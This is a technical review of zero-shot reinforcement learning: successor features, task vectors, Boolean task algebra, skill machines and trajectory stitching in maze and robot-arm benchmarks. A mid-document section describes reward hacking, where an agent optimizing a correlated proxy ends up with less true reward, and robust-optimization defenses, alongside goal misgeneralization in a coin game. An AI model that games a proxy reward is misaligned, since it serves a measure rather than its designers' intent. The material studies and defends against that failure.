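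Rupf and colleagues tested the method on 12 tasks with simulated walking and running bodies. Within five episodes, or 5,000 steps, it matched an agent that had fitted its task vector to 50,000 labelled states. They also prove that the total loss over n episodes grows no faster than in proportion to d√n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that the reward is in the span of the features and that the predictions are exact. If the reward differs from φ·w by up to ζ, the bound gains a term proportional to ζnd and no longer implies that the average loss shrinks to zero. The agent with 50,000 labels used least squares, so matching it means quickly finding the nearest reward the features can express, which may not be the reward the designer intended.

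*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports two further limits. In a grid where each cell has its own random reward, the agent's performance had barely levelled off after six episodes. When the grid's layout also varied during training, the agent failed altogether unless it had a separate way to infer which layout it was in.

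### Rewards that merely correlate

If the designer can neither express the true reward nor collect more data about it, they can only be cautious. Whenever the fit is imperfect, φ·w is only a proxy for the true reward. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan call a proxy ρ-correlated (r-correlated in their notation) if it has correlation ρ with the true reward in the situations a reference policy encounters. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy. In one of their examples, the reference policy is ordinary human driving, where higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But an agent that maximizes average speed can leave commuters worse off than human drivers do.

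Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the agent against every reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. For each policy, an adversary picks the reward from this set under which the policy does worst, and the agent chooses the policy whose worst case is best. They work out the adversary's choice exactly, which gives a guarantee:

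true improvement ≥ ρP − √(1−ρ²) · √(χ² − P²).

P is the policy's average proxy reward minus the reference policy's, in standard deviations of the proxy reward. The true improvement is the same difference for the true reward, in standard deviations of the true reward. χ² measures how much the policy's visits to states and actions differ from the reference policy's. It is the average of (L − 1)² under the reference policy, where L is the policy's visits to a state and action divided by the reference policy's visits to the same pair.

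Suppose a least-squares fit that includes a constant feature explains half the variance of the true reward under the reference policy, so the correlation is √0.5, or about 0.71. If a new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation and χ² is 1.5, the true reward rises by at least 0.21 standard deviations. If the policy moves further from the reference for the same proxy gain and χ² is 5, the formula allows the true reward to fall by up to 0.71 standard deviations. A designer who trusts the proxy less therefore has to keep the agent closer to behaviour that is known to be acceptable.

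The guarantee holds only if the true reward has the assumed correlation and the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does. The coin game fails the second condition when the coin is moved. As long as every coin lies at the end of its level, a reward for reaching the end and a reward for getting the coin have a correlation of exactly 1, so by the formula any gain in one is an equal gain in the other. But the reference policy never encounters a level with the coin somewhere else, so the guarantee doesn't apply there.

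In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. A policy's return is then the weights multiplied by its feature expectations. These are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy, or equivalently its successor features averaged over starting states. The adversary now chooses only the weights, and the designer can inspect them to see which features the policy would do the most harm by neglecting.

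The tests included simulated traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. In the pandemic, the proxy left out political costs, which the true reward weighted as heavily as infections. Both versions had better worst-case results than the earlier method from *Correlated Proxies*, which penalizes departures from the reference policy but otherwise optimizes the proxy as given, and both remained competitive on the true reward. The worst-case advantage is not surprising, because Liu and colleagues trained for the worst case. When the test rewards depended on features that were missing in training, the version with weighted features did worse, while the general one hardly changed. There is no established way to choose ρ. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood sugar.

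### Is this goal misgeneralization?

An onlooker couldn't distinguish an agent with w = (0.5, 0.5) from a network that learned to run to the end of the level, since both skilfully avoid the obstacles and miss the coin. They miss it because the labels, though all correct, fitted more than one goal.

When a reward lies outside the span of the features, the designer specifies the right reward, but the projection changes it and the agent pursues the changed reward. This is closer to giving an agent a badly written reward, except that the projection introduces the error. Whether it counts as goal misgeneralization depends on the definition. Shah and colleagues require that the agent could do the intended task with little further tuning. The HILP agents with 500 features clearly meet that condition, because a second of calculation raised their success from 9% to 80%. An agent with the single feature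 "coin or end here" doesn't, because no task vector would send it past a nearby end to a distant coin. Langosco and colleagues' definition, which is based only on behaviour, would count both.

The designer can check the goal before the agent moves by comparing φ·w with the true reward in each labelled state. This would have exposed the office robot's preference for the room without a desk. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) draw φ·w as a coloured map of a grid of 81 squares, which shows where the agent is trying to go. They also use V⁻¹ to identify the directions in feature space that the agent has not yet tested. In the coin game, the main untested direction would be (1, −1), a coin without an end or an end without a coin, so the designer should label those cases next.

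Such checks are harder with learned features. A task vector may consist of 500 unnamed numbers, and an untested direction may not correspond to anything a person can picture. A search like Sikchi and colleagues' makes the vector even harder to interpret, because it keeps whichever vector gets more reward, and they found that quite different vectors could perform equally well. The designer can also compare φ·w with the true reward only in states that someone has thought to label. The regret-based training of Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't require anyone to know in advance where two goals differ. But once it finds levels where they do, the network has to train on them with a reliable reward for the true goal, whereas an agent with an explicit task vector needs only one more label and a new fit. If that agent's features don't distinguish the coin from the end of the level, the label will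 expose the error but won't correct it, and the agent will have to learn a new feature and how each of its policies affects it.

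## Can goals be joined by "and", "or" and "not"?

An agent can have a feature for each property its designer cares about and still be unable to express a goal that combines two of those properties. Suppose a robot counts red objects and squares, and has time to empty one of three boxes. The designer wants red squares, so they add the task vector for red, (1, 0), to the one for squares, (0, 1).

| Contents of box | Red objects, squares | Value for w = (1, 1) | Red squares |
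|---|---|---|---|
| Two red squares | 2, 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Five red circles | 5, 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Three red circles, three blue squares | 3, 3 | 6 | 0 |

The robot empties the last box, which contains no red squares, and would choose the box of circles next. This happens because adding the vectors lets plenty of one property make up for a lack of the other, while "and" requires both. There is nothing wrong with the robot's predictions or policies.

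Other weights can't express the goal exactly either. A red square and a blue circle have one red object and one square between them, and so do a red circle and a blue square, so any weighted sum gives the two pairs the same total reward. But "red and square" should give the first pair 1 + 0 and the second 0 + 0, and "red or square" should give them 1 + 0 and 1 + 1. The designer can get closer to "and" by adding a feature that counts every object, with a weight of −1.5. A red square is then worth 0.5 and everything else is worth less than zero, so the robot picks the right box. But a blue circle is now worth −1.5, so the robot would prefer one red square to three red squares and a blue circle.

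### A feature for the conjunction

The exact fix is to add a feature that counts red squares. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes the general method, in which a non-linear combination of the existing features is added as a new feature with a weight of 1. Once the agent has learned to predict the new feature, it can add up rewards as before.

Joining goals with "and" works if the agent can tell at a single step whether all of them hold. It doesn't work for goals that depend on totals. Mertens and colleagues give the example of a work schedule for three people who handle toxic substances, where harm rises steeply around a dose of 25 in a day or 400 in a month. Someone who absorbs 20 a day stays below the daily threshold but reaches 600 in 30 days, and a feature that detects dangerous days wouldn't detect the monthly excess. In their simulation, an agent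 trained on monthly totals kept all three workers near 400 but sometimes exceeded the daily limit. The designer would have to include each worker's running total in the state to express both limits through ordinary rewards.

The number of conjunctions also grows quickly. With 10 yes-or-no properties, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and a designer who doesn't know which ones a future goal will need has to include them all. Leaving out these features can greatly reduce the reward earned. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) compares ordinary successor features with a method built for general rewards. The two did about equally well on nearly linear rewards, but ordinary successor features earned less than half as much as the other method on strongly non-linear ones.

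A designer could also try to combine the values of two skills instead of their task vectors. At the fork with three tracks described earlier, adding the values of the best apple policy and the best bottle policy gives 20, but no track offers more than 14. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) explains that such sums are too optimistic because they assume the agent can get both best results at once. Generalized policy improvement gives 10 in the same example, which is too pessimistic. Hunt and colleagues derive a correction from how much the two policies disagree about what to do. In principle, this correction makes the agent optimal for a weighted sum of the two rewards, but a weighted sum is still not equivalent to "and".

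### The Boolean Task Algebra

*A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) gets exact results by restricting the tasks. Each task ends when the agent reaches a goal, such as picking up one object. Ordinary values aren't enough to combine such tasks because they describe only the most convenient goal. If a red circle and a blue square are both nearby, an agent's value for "red" describes the circle and its value for "square" describes the blue square. Neither value describes a red square further away.

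The agent therefore learns an extended value function, which gives a separate value for each goal. During training, it receives a very large penalty if it ends at a goal other than the one it is pursuing, so it learns a route to every goal, wanted or not. In the following example, the reward is -0.1 for each step, 2 for a wanted object and 0 for an unwanted one.

| Object | Steps away | Red | Square | Red and square | Red or square | Not red |
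|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| Blue square | 3 | −0.3 | 1.7 | −0.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Blue circle | 4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 1.6 |
| Red square | 6 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

For "and", the agent takes the smaller of the two values for each object, and for "or" it takes the larger. For "not", it adds the object's values in two other tasks, one where every object is wanted and one where none is, then subtracts its value in the original task. For the red circle, this gives 1.8 + (−0.2) − 1.8 = −0.2. The agent then goes for the object with the highest value, which is the red square for "and", the red circle for "or" and the blue square for "not red".

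An agent can build up to 2^(2^K) tasks in this way from K base tasks, so two base tasks give up to 16. In a grid with 40 goals, Nangue Tasse and colleagues needed 7 base tasks, whereas an earlier method that had only "or" needed 40. They also trained an agent on two tasks in a video game, collecting blue objects and collecting squares, with images as input. Without further training, the agent could collect blue squares, anything that was blue or square, and anything that was one but not the other.

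The proofs rest on these assumptions:

- Every action has a single certain result, which is the same in all tasks.
- All tasks have the same possible end states, and an episode stops when the agent reaches one.
- Rewards before the end are the same in all tasks.
- Each end state pays one of only two amounts, depending on whether the task calls for it.

In practice, Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that the agent still did well when they relaxed several of these assumptions. The last one is also unnecessary for combining values. *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the method to graded rewards, but the meaning of "not" then depends on the highest and lowest rewards the designer allows. For example, negating a goal worth 1.5 makes it worth 0.5 if rewards run from 0 to 2, but leaves it at 1.5 if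 they run from 0 to 3.

### Choosing from a list of goals

Each row of values in the table contains only two different numbers. The red square, for example, is worth 1.4 whenever the task calls for it and −0.6 whenever it doesn't. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that this always happens under the assumptions above. The best route to a goal is the same in every task, so only the final reward can differ.

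An agent therefore needs just two extended value functions, one for a task where every goal is wanted and one for a task where none is. To combine tasks, it works out which goals are wanted, then copies the values for those goals from the first function and the values for the rest from the second. "And" selects the goals wanted in both tasks, "or" selects those wanted in at least one, and "not" selects those a task leaves unwanted. *World Value Functions* (2022) had already shown that a single extended value function is enough if the agent also knows the final rewards of the new task. In the example, the agent could subtract 2 from an object's value when wanted to get its value when unwanted.

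Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof compared using the two functions with using the original, larger set of base tasks in mazes with 4, 8 and 16 goals. Both methods eventually produced optimal policies, but the two-function method needed less training and combined tasks faster. In the video game, the original method needed fewer training steps per function but more in total, and its extra functions didn't improve the final result.

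The list of wanted goals is also a task vector. If an agent has one feature for each goal, it can express any Boolean task of this kind by giving every wanted goal a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0. So weighted sums can express "and" given enough features, and the robot with the three boxes failed because "red" and "square" were too few. A designer can read the list as easily as a short task vector, but someone still has to choose the right goals for it.

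### When actions have uncertain results

The shortcut fails in some worlds with random outcomes. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's counterexample amounts to a lobby with lifts to several rooms. Each possible group of rooms has its own lift, which takes the agent to a random room in that group. Taking a lift gives a reward of −0.5/n², where n is the number of rooms in its group, and arriving in a wanted room gives a reward of 1. With three rooms, A, B and C, there are seven lifts. The table shows the average return from three of them.

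| Lift | Cost | Only A wanted | A or B wanted | Any room wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or B | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A, B or C | 0.056 | 0.278 | 0.611 | 0.944 |

If either A or B will do, the best choice is the lift that goes to one of them at random. But an agent trained to reach each room separately has learned to avoid that lift, because half the time it leads to the wrong room. The agent takes the lift to A or the lift to B instead, and earns 0.5 rather than 0.875. Each of the seven possible sets of wanted rooms has a different best lift, and with 16 rooms there would be 65,535 such sets.

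Successor features would solve this example. With a feature for each room and one for the cost, the agent could predict each lift's chance of reaching each room and add up the chances for the wanted rooms. This is easy because the episode ends after one ride. If the agent had to take several lifts in a row, its predictions would again depend on its stored policies.

The loss is often smaller in less contrived worlds. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also made agents slip in a random direction in the maze with 16 goals. Both methods stayed close to the best possible return when slips were rare. They fell further below it as slips became more common, though selecting from two functions lost less than combining many.

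### Adding order and prohibitions

In the algebra, "and" means a single goal that meets both conditions, so it can't express "get coffee and then go to the office". *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) expresses such tasks in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". It converts the formula into a finite state machine, a chart of stages with a condition for moving from each stage to the next. At each stage, the agent uses Boolean operations to combine its skills into one that meets the current condition. The agent also tracks whether it has broken a rule along the way, so if it must bring coffee without ever breaking a decoration, it avoids decorations on the route as well as at the destination.

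The agent will always complete the task if its skills are exact, its actions are deterministic, and it can meet every condition from every state. It may take longer than necessary because it plans each stage separately. If one coffee machine is 3 steps from the agent and 12 from the office, and another is 5 steps from the agent and 4 from the office, the agent goes to the nearer machine and walks 15 steps instead of 9.

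In a simulated office, Nangue Tasse and colleagues' agent learned 11 skills in 100,000 steps. It then performed near-optimally on four tasks without further training, while an agent that learned by ordinary trial and error never managed the longest one. In the video game, one task was to keep collecting blue objects or squares but never blue squares. The agent's average return was close to the best possible, but it sometimes failed on this task and another hard one because small errors in its learned skills added up. How reliably the agent obeys a "never" in the formula therefore depends on how reliable its skills are.

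### Goals that are not sums of rewards

Some goals concern the agent's behaviour as a whole, such as pressing each of two buttons half the time. No choice of rewards for the buttons makes this even split the single best policy. If one button gives more reward, the best policy is to press only that one, and if they give the same reward, every policy is equally good.

*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) uses an example of this kind to show what ordinary forward-backward representations can miss. Its version gives the agent a bonus for acting randomly during training. The length of the task vector sets how random the agent's policy is, from completely random at length 0 to almost deterministic near length 1. The designer writes the goal as a function of how often the agent visits each state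 and takes each action. To find a policy, the agent tries many task vectors, predicts the visits each would produce, and keeps the one that scores best on the goal.

Bagatella and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable function of the visits, some task vector comes as close as desired to the best possible score. The proof assumes exact training and enough dimensions, and it doesn't guarantee that the search will find that vector.

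They tested seven kinds of goal in a simple environment where the agent's first action determines where it stays. When both versions had a separate model to predict visits, the soft version averaged 0.89 and the ordinary one 0.68. Without it, the averages were 0.63 and 0.54. With the model, the soft version scored 0.90 and the ordinary one 0.37 on exploring as widely as possible, while both scored 0.99 on ordinary rewards. The soft version also scored 0.65 on a goal with a constraint, where the ordinary one scored zero, but with only three training runs the margin of error was 0.52.

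Even this method can't express every requirement, because the function depends only on average visits. A robot that brings two apples on half its trips and two bottles on the others has the same averages as one that brings one of each on every trip. If the designer needs both on every trip, the state has to include what the robot is already carrying. Because the task vector comes from a search, a designer who wants to check the goal has to read the function rather than the vector.

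### Trade-offs and requirements

Linear weights express trade-offs well, such as how much extra walking a red square is worth, but they're less suited to prohibitions. If breaking a decoration has a weight of −5, the agent will break one whenever that gains it more than 5 elsewhere. To reliably prevent this with a larger penalty, the designer has to know the most the agent could gain.

Boolean operations have the opposite weakness. An agent asked for "red or square" takes the nearby red circle, and the designer can't tell it that a red square would be somewhat better. Graded rewards let the designer express that preference, but the rewards an agent gets before reaching the goal are still the same in every task. The designer therefore can't change the penalty for each step to ask for speed in one task and a slower, gentler route in another.

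A Boolean requirement is also less strict than it looks, because the agent still maximizes reward. If the red square disappears from the table of objects, the highest value left under "red and square" is −0.2, for the red circle. The agent picks up the circle because that ends the episode with the least loss of reward. It does the same if the red square is more than 22 steps away, since the walk then loses more reward than the square adds. To prevent this, the designer has to check that at least one wanted goal is within reach, and make the difference between the two final rewards larger than the reward lost on the longest walk.

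## Can an agent chain known tasks into one it has never performed?

The office agent in *Skill Machines* received its stages in order, as a logical formula. If a designer names only the final goal, the agent has to work out the stages itself. Suppose it learns from recordings of bicycle couriers. Some couriers ride from the depot to the market square and others from the square to the station, but none from the depot to the station. An agent that can still make the whole trip is said to stitch the two kinds of recording together, with the square as its waypoint.

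Plain imitation doesn't train an agent to chain known tasks. In goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, a network receives the current state and a goal, and learns to predict the courier's next action. The goals in training are states that the same courier reached later in the same recording. The network learns to go north from the depot when the goal is the square, and east from the square when the goal is the station. No training example pairs the depot with the station as the goal, so training doesn't determine what the network does in that case. It might go east, as couriers bound for the station always do in the recordings, and ride into a wall.

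An agent that learns predictions one step at a time can combine trips from separate recordings. If each trip counts as one step and γ is 0.5, the discounted number of visits to the station from the square is 1. From the depot, the next arrival is in the square, so the prediction for the station is 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, although no courier went from the depot to the station. An agent that only counts what followed within each recording would predict 0.

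An agent can chain two recordings directly only if both pass through exactly the same state. *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, which often crosses its own path, with a fly in an empty room, which rarely does. The paper uses "exact stitching" for cases where two recordings share a waypoint, and "generalized stitching" for cases where they share none and the agent has to bridge the gap between two different states.

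In a test of exact stitching, agents trained to carry boxes from one quarter of a grid to an adjacent quarter had to carry them to the diagonally opposite quarter. An agent that learned one step at a time was nearly perfect with one box but never succeeded with four. It sometimes carried one box to the final quarter while others were still in the intermediate quarter, which produced an arrangement it had never seen. In a test of generalized stitching that involved no unfamiliar arrangements, agents that learned only from whole recordings also did well. Using larger networks helped more than switching between the two ways of learning.

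### Making a distant goal resemble a nearby one

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Representation Alignment*, try to get agents trained by imitation to stitch tasks together by changing how the network represents goals. An encoder is a network that turns an image or a sentence into a list of numbers, called a code. If the station's code is close to the square's, an agent at the depot whose goal is the station will do roughly what it learned to do for the square, and go north. Once it reaches the square, it can imitate the couriers who have ridden from there to the station.

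The method, TRA for short, has three encoders: φ for the present state, ψ for a future state that may serve as a goal, and ξ for a written instruction. It trains φ and ψ with a contrastive loss, which rewards the network for picking out the true future of each state from a batch of candidates. For a state sᵢ and a later state sᵢ⁺ from the same recording, the loss is

−log [ exp(φ(sᵢ)·ψ(sᵢ⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(sᵢ)·ψ(sⱼ⁺)) ],

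where the sum runs over all the future states in the batch. Suppose there are four candidates, and the product φ·ψ is 2 for the true future and 0 for the other three. The fraction is then 0.71 and the loss is 0.34. Raising the product for the true future to 4 reduces the loss to 0.05. A mirror-image term picks out the right present for each future.

The states after an arrival in the square include other moments in the square and, later, the station. So ψ(square) and ψ(station) must both match φ(square), which makes them resemble each other. A second contrastive loss matches each instruction's code to the code of the recording's final state.

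The policy learns to imitate the demonstrator's action, given the current state and the code for either a goal or an instruction. It uses no reward, value function or explicit plan, so any ability to chain tasks has to come from the codes.

### Thirteen tasks for a robot arm

Myers and colleagues trained the system on more than 50,000 recordings of a robot arm handling objects on a table. They drew the gap between a state and its future state at random, with an average of about 20 time steps. They tested the robot on 13 tasks in four kinds of scene. The drawer scene had single-step tasks, such as closing the drawer. The tasks in the other scenes required combinations of steps absent from the recordings. The table shows success rates when the robot was given written instructions.

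| Combined tasks | TRA | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Similar steps in a row, such as moving several spoons | 88.9% | 30.0% |
| A general instruction, such as "put the food items in the bowl" | 83.3% | 43.3% |
| Steps that depend on earlier ones, such as emptying a closed drawer | 60.0% | 33.3% |

When the robot received a picture of the goal instead, TRA's lead in the last two rows was smaller (60% against 46.7%, and 43.3% against 20%).

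Myers and colleagues report an overall improvement of more than 40%. The most direct comparison is with GRIF, a rival that in this experiment was the same system without the temporal loss. Averaged over all 13 tasks with written instructions, GRIF succeeded 20% of the time and TRA 78%. The next best method, plain imitation with instructions, reached 31%. These differences are large, but each task had only 5 to 10 trials. The rivals had 5, so one success could change a rival's score on a task by 20 percentage points. On the single-step drawer tasks, TRA's advantage was not statistically significant, which fits the explanation that the temporal loss helps the robot combine skills more than it helps the robot perform each one.

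In most of TRA's failures, the robot misjudged depth and closed its gripper too early or opened it too late. Its policy also predicts a single typical action, so where demonstrators had acted in two different ways, it could choose an average that matched neither. These are capability failures, and imitating the demonstrators with better representations does not fix them.

### A bound that assumes the waypoint

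Myers and colleagues also prove a limit on the imitation error for tasks up to α times as long as those in the recordings:

error on long tasks ≤ error in training + (α−1)/(2α) + (α−2)/(2α),

where the last term applies only if α is greater than 2. The error is the average squared difference between the agent's action and the expert's, on a scale where it can't exceed 1. The extra terms add up to 0.25 for tasks twice as long, 0.63 for tasks four times as long and 0.85 for tasks ten times as long. They approach 1 as α grows, so for very long tasks the formula rules out almost nothing.

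The proof assumes that the encoders are optimal for their training objective and that every state is equally likely at every point in a recording. More importantly, it assumes that the policy acts as if it drew a waypoint from the states that tend to precede the goal and then headed for that waypoint, which is the behavior the method is meant to produce. The theorem therefore bounds how much worse an agent does on long tasks if it already behaves this way, but experiments are needed to show whether a trained network does.

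### OGBench

Simulations allow many more trials than a physical robot arm. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes eight types of simulated environment with 85 sets of recordings. In some, a point, a four-legged robot or a humanoid crosses a maze, or the four-legged robot dribbles a ball. In others, a robot arm moves cubes, opens drawers and windows, or presses buttons to solve a puzzle. In the last, the agent draws pictures with simulated sand, fire and other materials.

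The mazes come with three kinds of recording: long trips between random places, random wandering, and "stitch" recordings, which each cover at most four cells. Agents that learn from stitch recordings may have to join up to eight of them. In the largest maze, the goal can be 30 cells away, according to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025).

Each task has five start-goal pairs, and the score is the average success rate. The goal is a complete state, including the robot's joint angles, but in the mazes only the robot's position counts towards success. An agent that also tried to match the joint angles there would be doing more than the score requires.

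Park, Frans and colleagues tested six methods. HIQL, which first chooses a subgoal and then an action, was the best at stitching in the four-legged robot's mazes. It succeeded 94% of the time in the medium maze, 67% in the large one and 2% in the giant one.

TRA beat plain imitation in four of the five stitch environments that Myers and colleagues tested, but did worse at dribbling a ball. Its advantage over agents that learn values disappeared when the recordings already contained long trips. With those recordings, TRA scored 35% in the large maze for a four-legged robot, while the best of the value-learning agents scored 83%.

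### Predicting the code of a later state

The contrastive loss partly works against stitching. Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, point out that training can use two states from different recordings only as a false pair. The depot and the station never occur in the same recording, so whenever both appear in a batch, the loss pushes their codes apart.

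Lawson and colleagues propose BYOL-γ, a method that does not use false pairs. BYOL, short for "bootstrap your own latent", is a form of latent prediction that usually predicts the code of the next state. BYOL-γ instead predicts the code of a state *k* steps ahead, where *k* is 1 with probability 1−γ, 2 with probability γ(1−γ), and so on.

The corridor with three rooms shows how this relates to the successor representation. With γ = 0.5, an agent in A has to predict B's code half the time and C's code the other half. If the codes are the features for water and food, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of (1, 0) and (1, 1). This average is (1, 0.5), half of ψ(A) = (2, 1). In general, the best prediction is the successor features multiplied by 1−γ.

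The encoder and predictor learn at the same time, so these are successor features of codes that keep changing. Lawson and colleagues prove that the encoder and predictor together approximate the successor representation itself if there are finitely many states, all states are equally common, the networks are linear and the initial codes are uncorrelated. Travel between any two states must also be equally likely in both directions, so the theorem doesn't cover, for example, a city with one-way streets.

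BYOL-γ also doesn't remove the problem of separate recordings. If every courier rides only one leg, its training targets at the depot never include the station, just as counting within recordings gave 0. But the same encoder has to make the square predictable from the depot and the station predictable from the square, which can indirectly relate the codes for all three places. Lawson and colleagues also tested TD-SR, a method that learns one step at a time and so would get the 0.5 directly. It resembles a forward-backward representation for a single policy.

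Each policy still learned by imitation, with the prediction as an additional loss. The table shows success rates in per cent. Every task used stitch recordings except the last, in which a robot arm rearranges household objects.

| Task | Imitation | TRA | TD-SR | BYOL-γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 45 | 54 | 64 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 3 | 11 | 23 | 19 |
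| Humanoid, medium maze | 29 | 45 | 42 | 51 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 6 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| Dribbling a ball | 24 | 14 | 22 | 25 |
| Medium maze from images | 67 | 52 | 49 | 68 |
| Large maze from images | 24 | 17 | 29 | 26 |
| Household objects from images | 12 | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Average | 26 | 27 | 32 | 35 |

BYOL-γ has the best average, and its advantage depends on predicting far ahead. When Lawson and colleagues set γ to 0, so that the network predicted only the next code, the average over the first seven tasks fell from 33% to 24%. A full forward-backward agent, which learns its policy from predicted values rather than mainly by imitation, averaged 17% on the first five tasks, half of BYOL-γ's average.

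Lawson and colleagues tried four strengths of the additional loss for each method and kept the best one for every task. Plain imitation has no such setting to tune, so the table somewhat favours the other three methods. But plain imitation saw the present image and the goal image stacked together, while the other methods encoded them separately. With separate encoders, its success in the medium maze from images dropped from 67% to 37%, well below BYOL-γ's 68%.

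To see how success changes with distance, Lawson and colleagues placed goals at intervals along the shortest path to each original goal. Every method succeeded less often once the goal was more than about four cells away, the length of the longest recording. BYOL-γ's success rate fell most slowly. No method ever reached the distant goals in the giant maze.

Lawson and colleagues also measured how closely the similarity of two places' codes tracked the length of the shortest path between them. The correlation was 0.66 for BYOL-γ, 0.53 for TD-SR, 0.32 for TRA and 0.27 for one-step BYOL. The methods' average success in the mazes followed the same order. Four methods are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests these codes help by representing how far apart places are.

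### Could the agent mistake the waypoint for the goal?

If goals that follow one another have similar codes, the agent may confuse them. Treating the station like the square helps when the agent is at the depot, but would make it stop once it reaches the square.

Two goals that share a route could also become hard to tell apart. Suppose another road leads from the square to the harbour. If all codes have length 1, and the codes for the station and the harbour are each at an angle of 20° to the square's, the angle between those two codes is at most 40°. Their similarity is then at least 0.77, even if the station and the harbour are at opposite ends of the city, so an agent with a parcel for the station might take it to the harbour.

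Imitation training works against this confusion. Couriers leave the square in different directions for the station and the harbour, so the network has to keep the two codes different enough to predict which way they turn. It can learn to respond to a very small difference if that difference helps predict the turns in the recordings. Confusion seems more likely for a goal two or more recordings beyond the square, because no courier has left the square on the way there.

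It is only a hypothesis that trained agents confuse goals in this way. Nobody appears to have counted how often they settle at a waypoint or go to another goal on the same route. OGBench scores don't show this because they only record whether the agent reached the goal. An agent that waits in the square until time runs out gets the same zero as one that falls over at the depot.

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, come closest to measuring the loss in performance. They gave goal codes from several methods to a separate agent that learned values from OGBench recordings. Over 13 tasks, the agent averaged 34% with the original goals, 19% with BYOL-γ codes and 15% with TRA codes. In the medium point maze, where steering is easy, the figures were 78%, 37% and 3%. Merged goals would produce this pattern, but so would codes that had lost other information the agent needed.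 The recordings were also not stitch datasets, so the codes had less opportunity to help.

The best weight for the temporal loss varied by task. Myers and colleagues set it to 100 in large mazes, 60 in medium ones and only 20 in tasks that didn't require stitching. In *MSPR* (2026), removing a temporal alignment loss clearly hurt performance overall but improved it on two tasks with camera images. Both findings suggest that alignment has a drawback, though neither shows that the drawback is confusion between goals.

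Researchers have directly observed two related cases in which the codes capture little about progress through a task. *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) examines Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled maze. A standard contrastive loss grouped states by maze, because the wall layout is enough to tell a true future from a false one. The codes therefore contained little information about how far the player had got. According to *PRTS* (2026), a simple way of matching robot states to written instructions has a similar effect. The method pushes all states of a task towards the same similarity with the instruction, so the codes can identify the task but are largely insensitive to how close it is to completion.

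Robots do sometimes stop early. Myers and colleagues compared TRA with AWR, a method that imitates recorded actions more strongly the more they seem to bring the goal closer. When the goal image showed three food items in a bowl, the robot using AWR put in the banana and stopped, while the robot using TRA put in all three. Myers and colleagues attribute AWR's failure to its lack of the temporal loss. The box-carrying agent made the opposite mistake by heading for the final goal before it had finished at the waypoint.

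A direct test would vary the quality of the codes and record where the agent ends up. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) has a suitable design, which starts with codes that contain the exact distances in a maze and adds increasing noise to them without changing how the agent learns. If merged codes cause the confusion, an agent whose codes for the square and the station have become alike should competently pursue the wrong goal, stopping in the square even though it can still ride on to the station when its codes are exact.

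### Keeping the waypoint separate

Goals can share a route without having almost the same code. Park, Mann and Levine represent a goal by its distance in time from every state, which they call a dual representation. With two-way streets and one step for each road, the example gives:

| Goal | From depot | From square | From station | From harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
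| Station | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harbour | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The station and the harbour have the same entries for the depot and the square but differ in the last two columns, so the agent can tell them apart. Park, Mann and Levine prove that the complete list always contains enough information for an optimal policy. In practice they have to learn a short approximation. With that approximation, their agent averaged 41% on the same 13 tasks, compared with 34% for the original goals.

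The agent can also choose the waypoint explicitly. Lawson and colleagues added a second network that picks a subgoal 25 steps ahead for the first network to pursue. This raised BYOL-γ's average on seven tasks from 37% to 45%. HIQL, which also chooses subgoals but learns a value function, averaged 63%.

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) calculates the waypoints directly from the codes. If a single encoder produces all the codes, the dot product of two codes is the same in both directions, so it can't represent a one-way street. The method therefore learns a rotation that represents one stage of a trip. For example, suppose the codes lie on a circle and each stage typically turns them by 30°. A goal 90° ahead then needs three stages, with waypoints at 30° and 60°, while a goal 30° ahead needs no waypoint. The agent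 uses the codes to estimate which waypoints are within reach and heads for the furthest of them.

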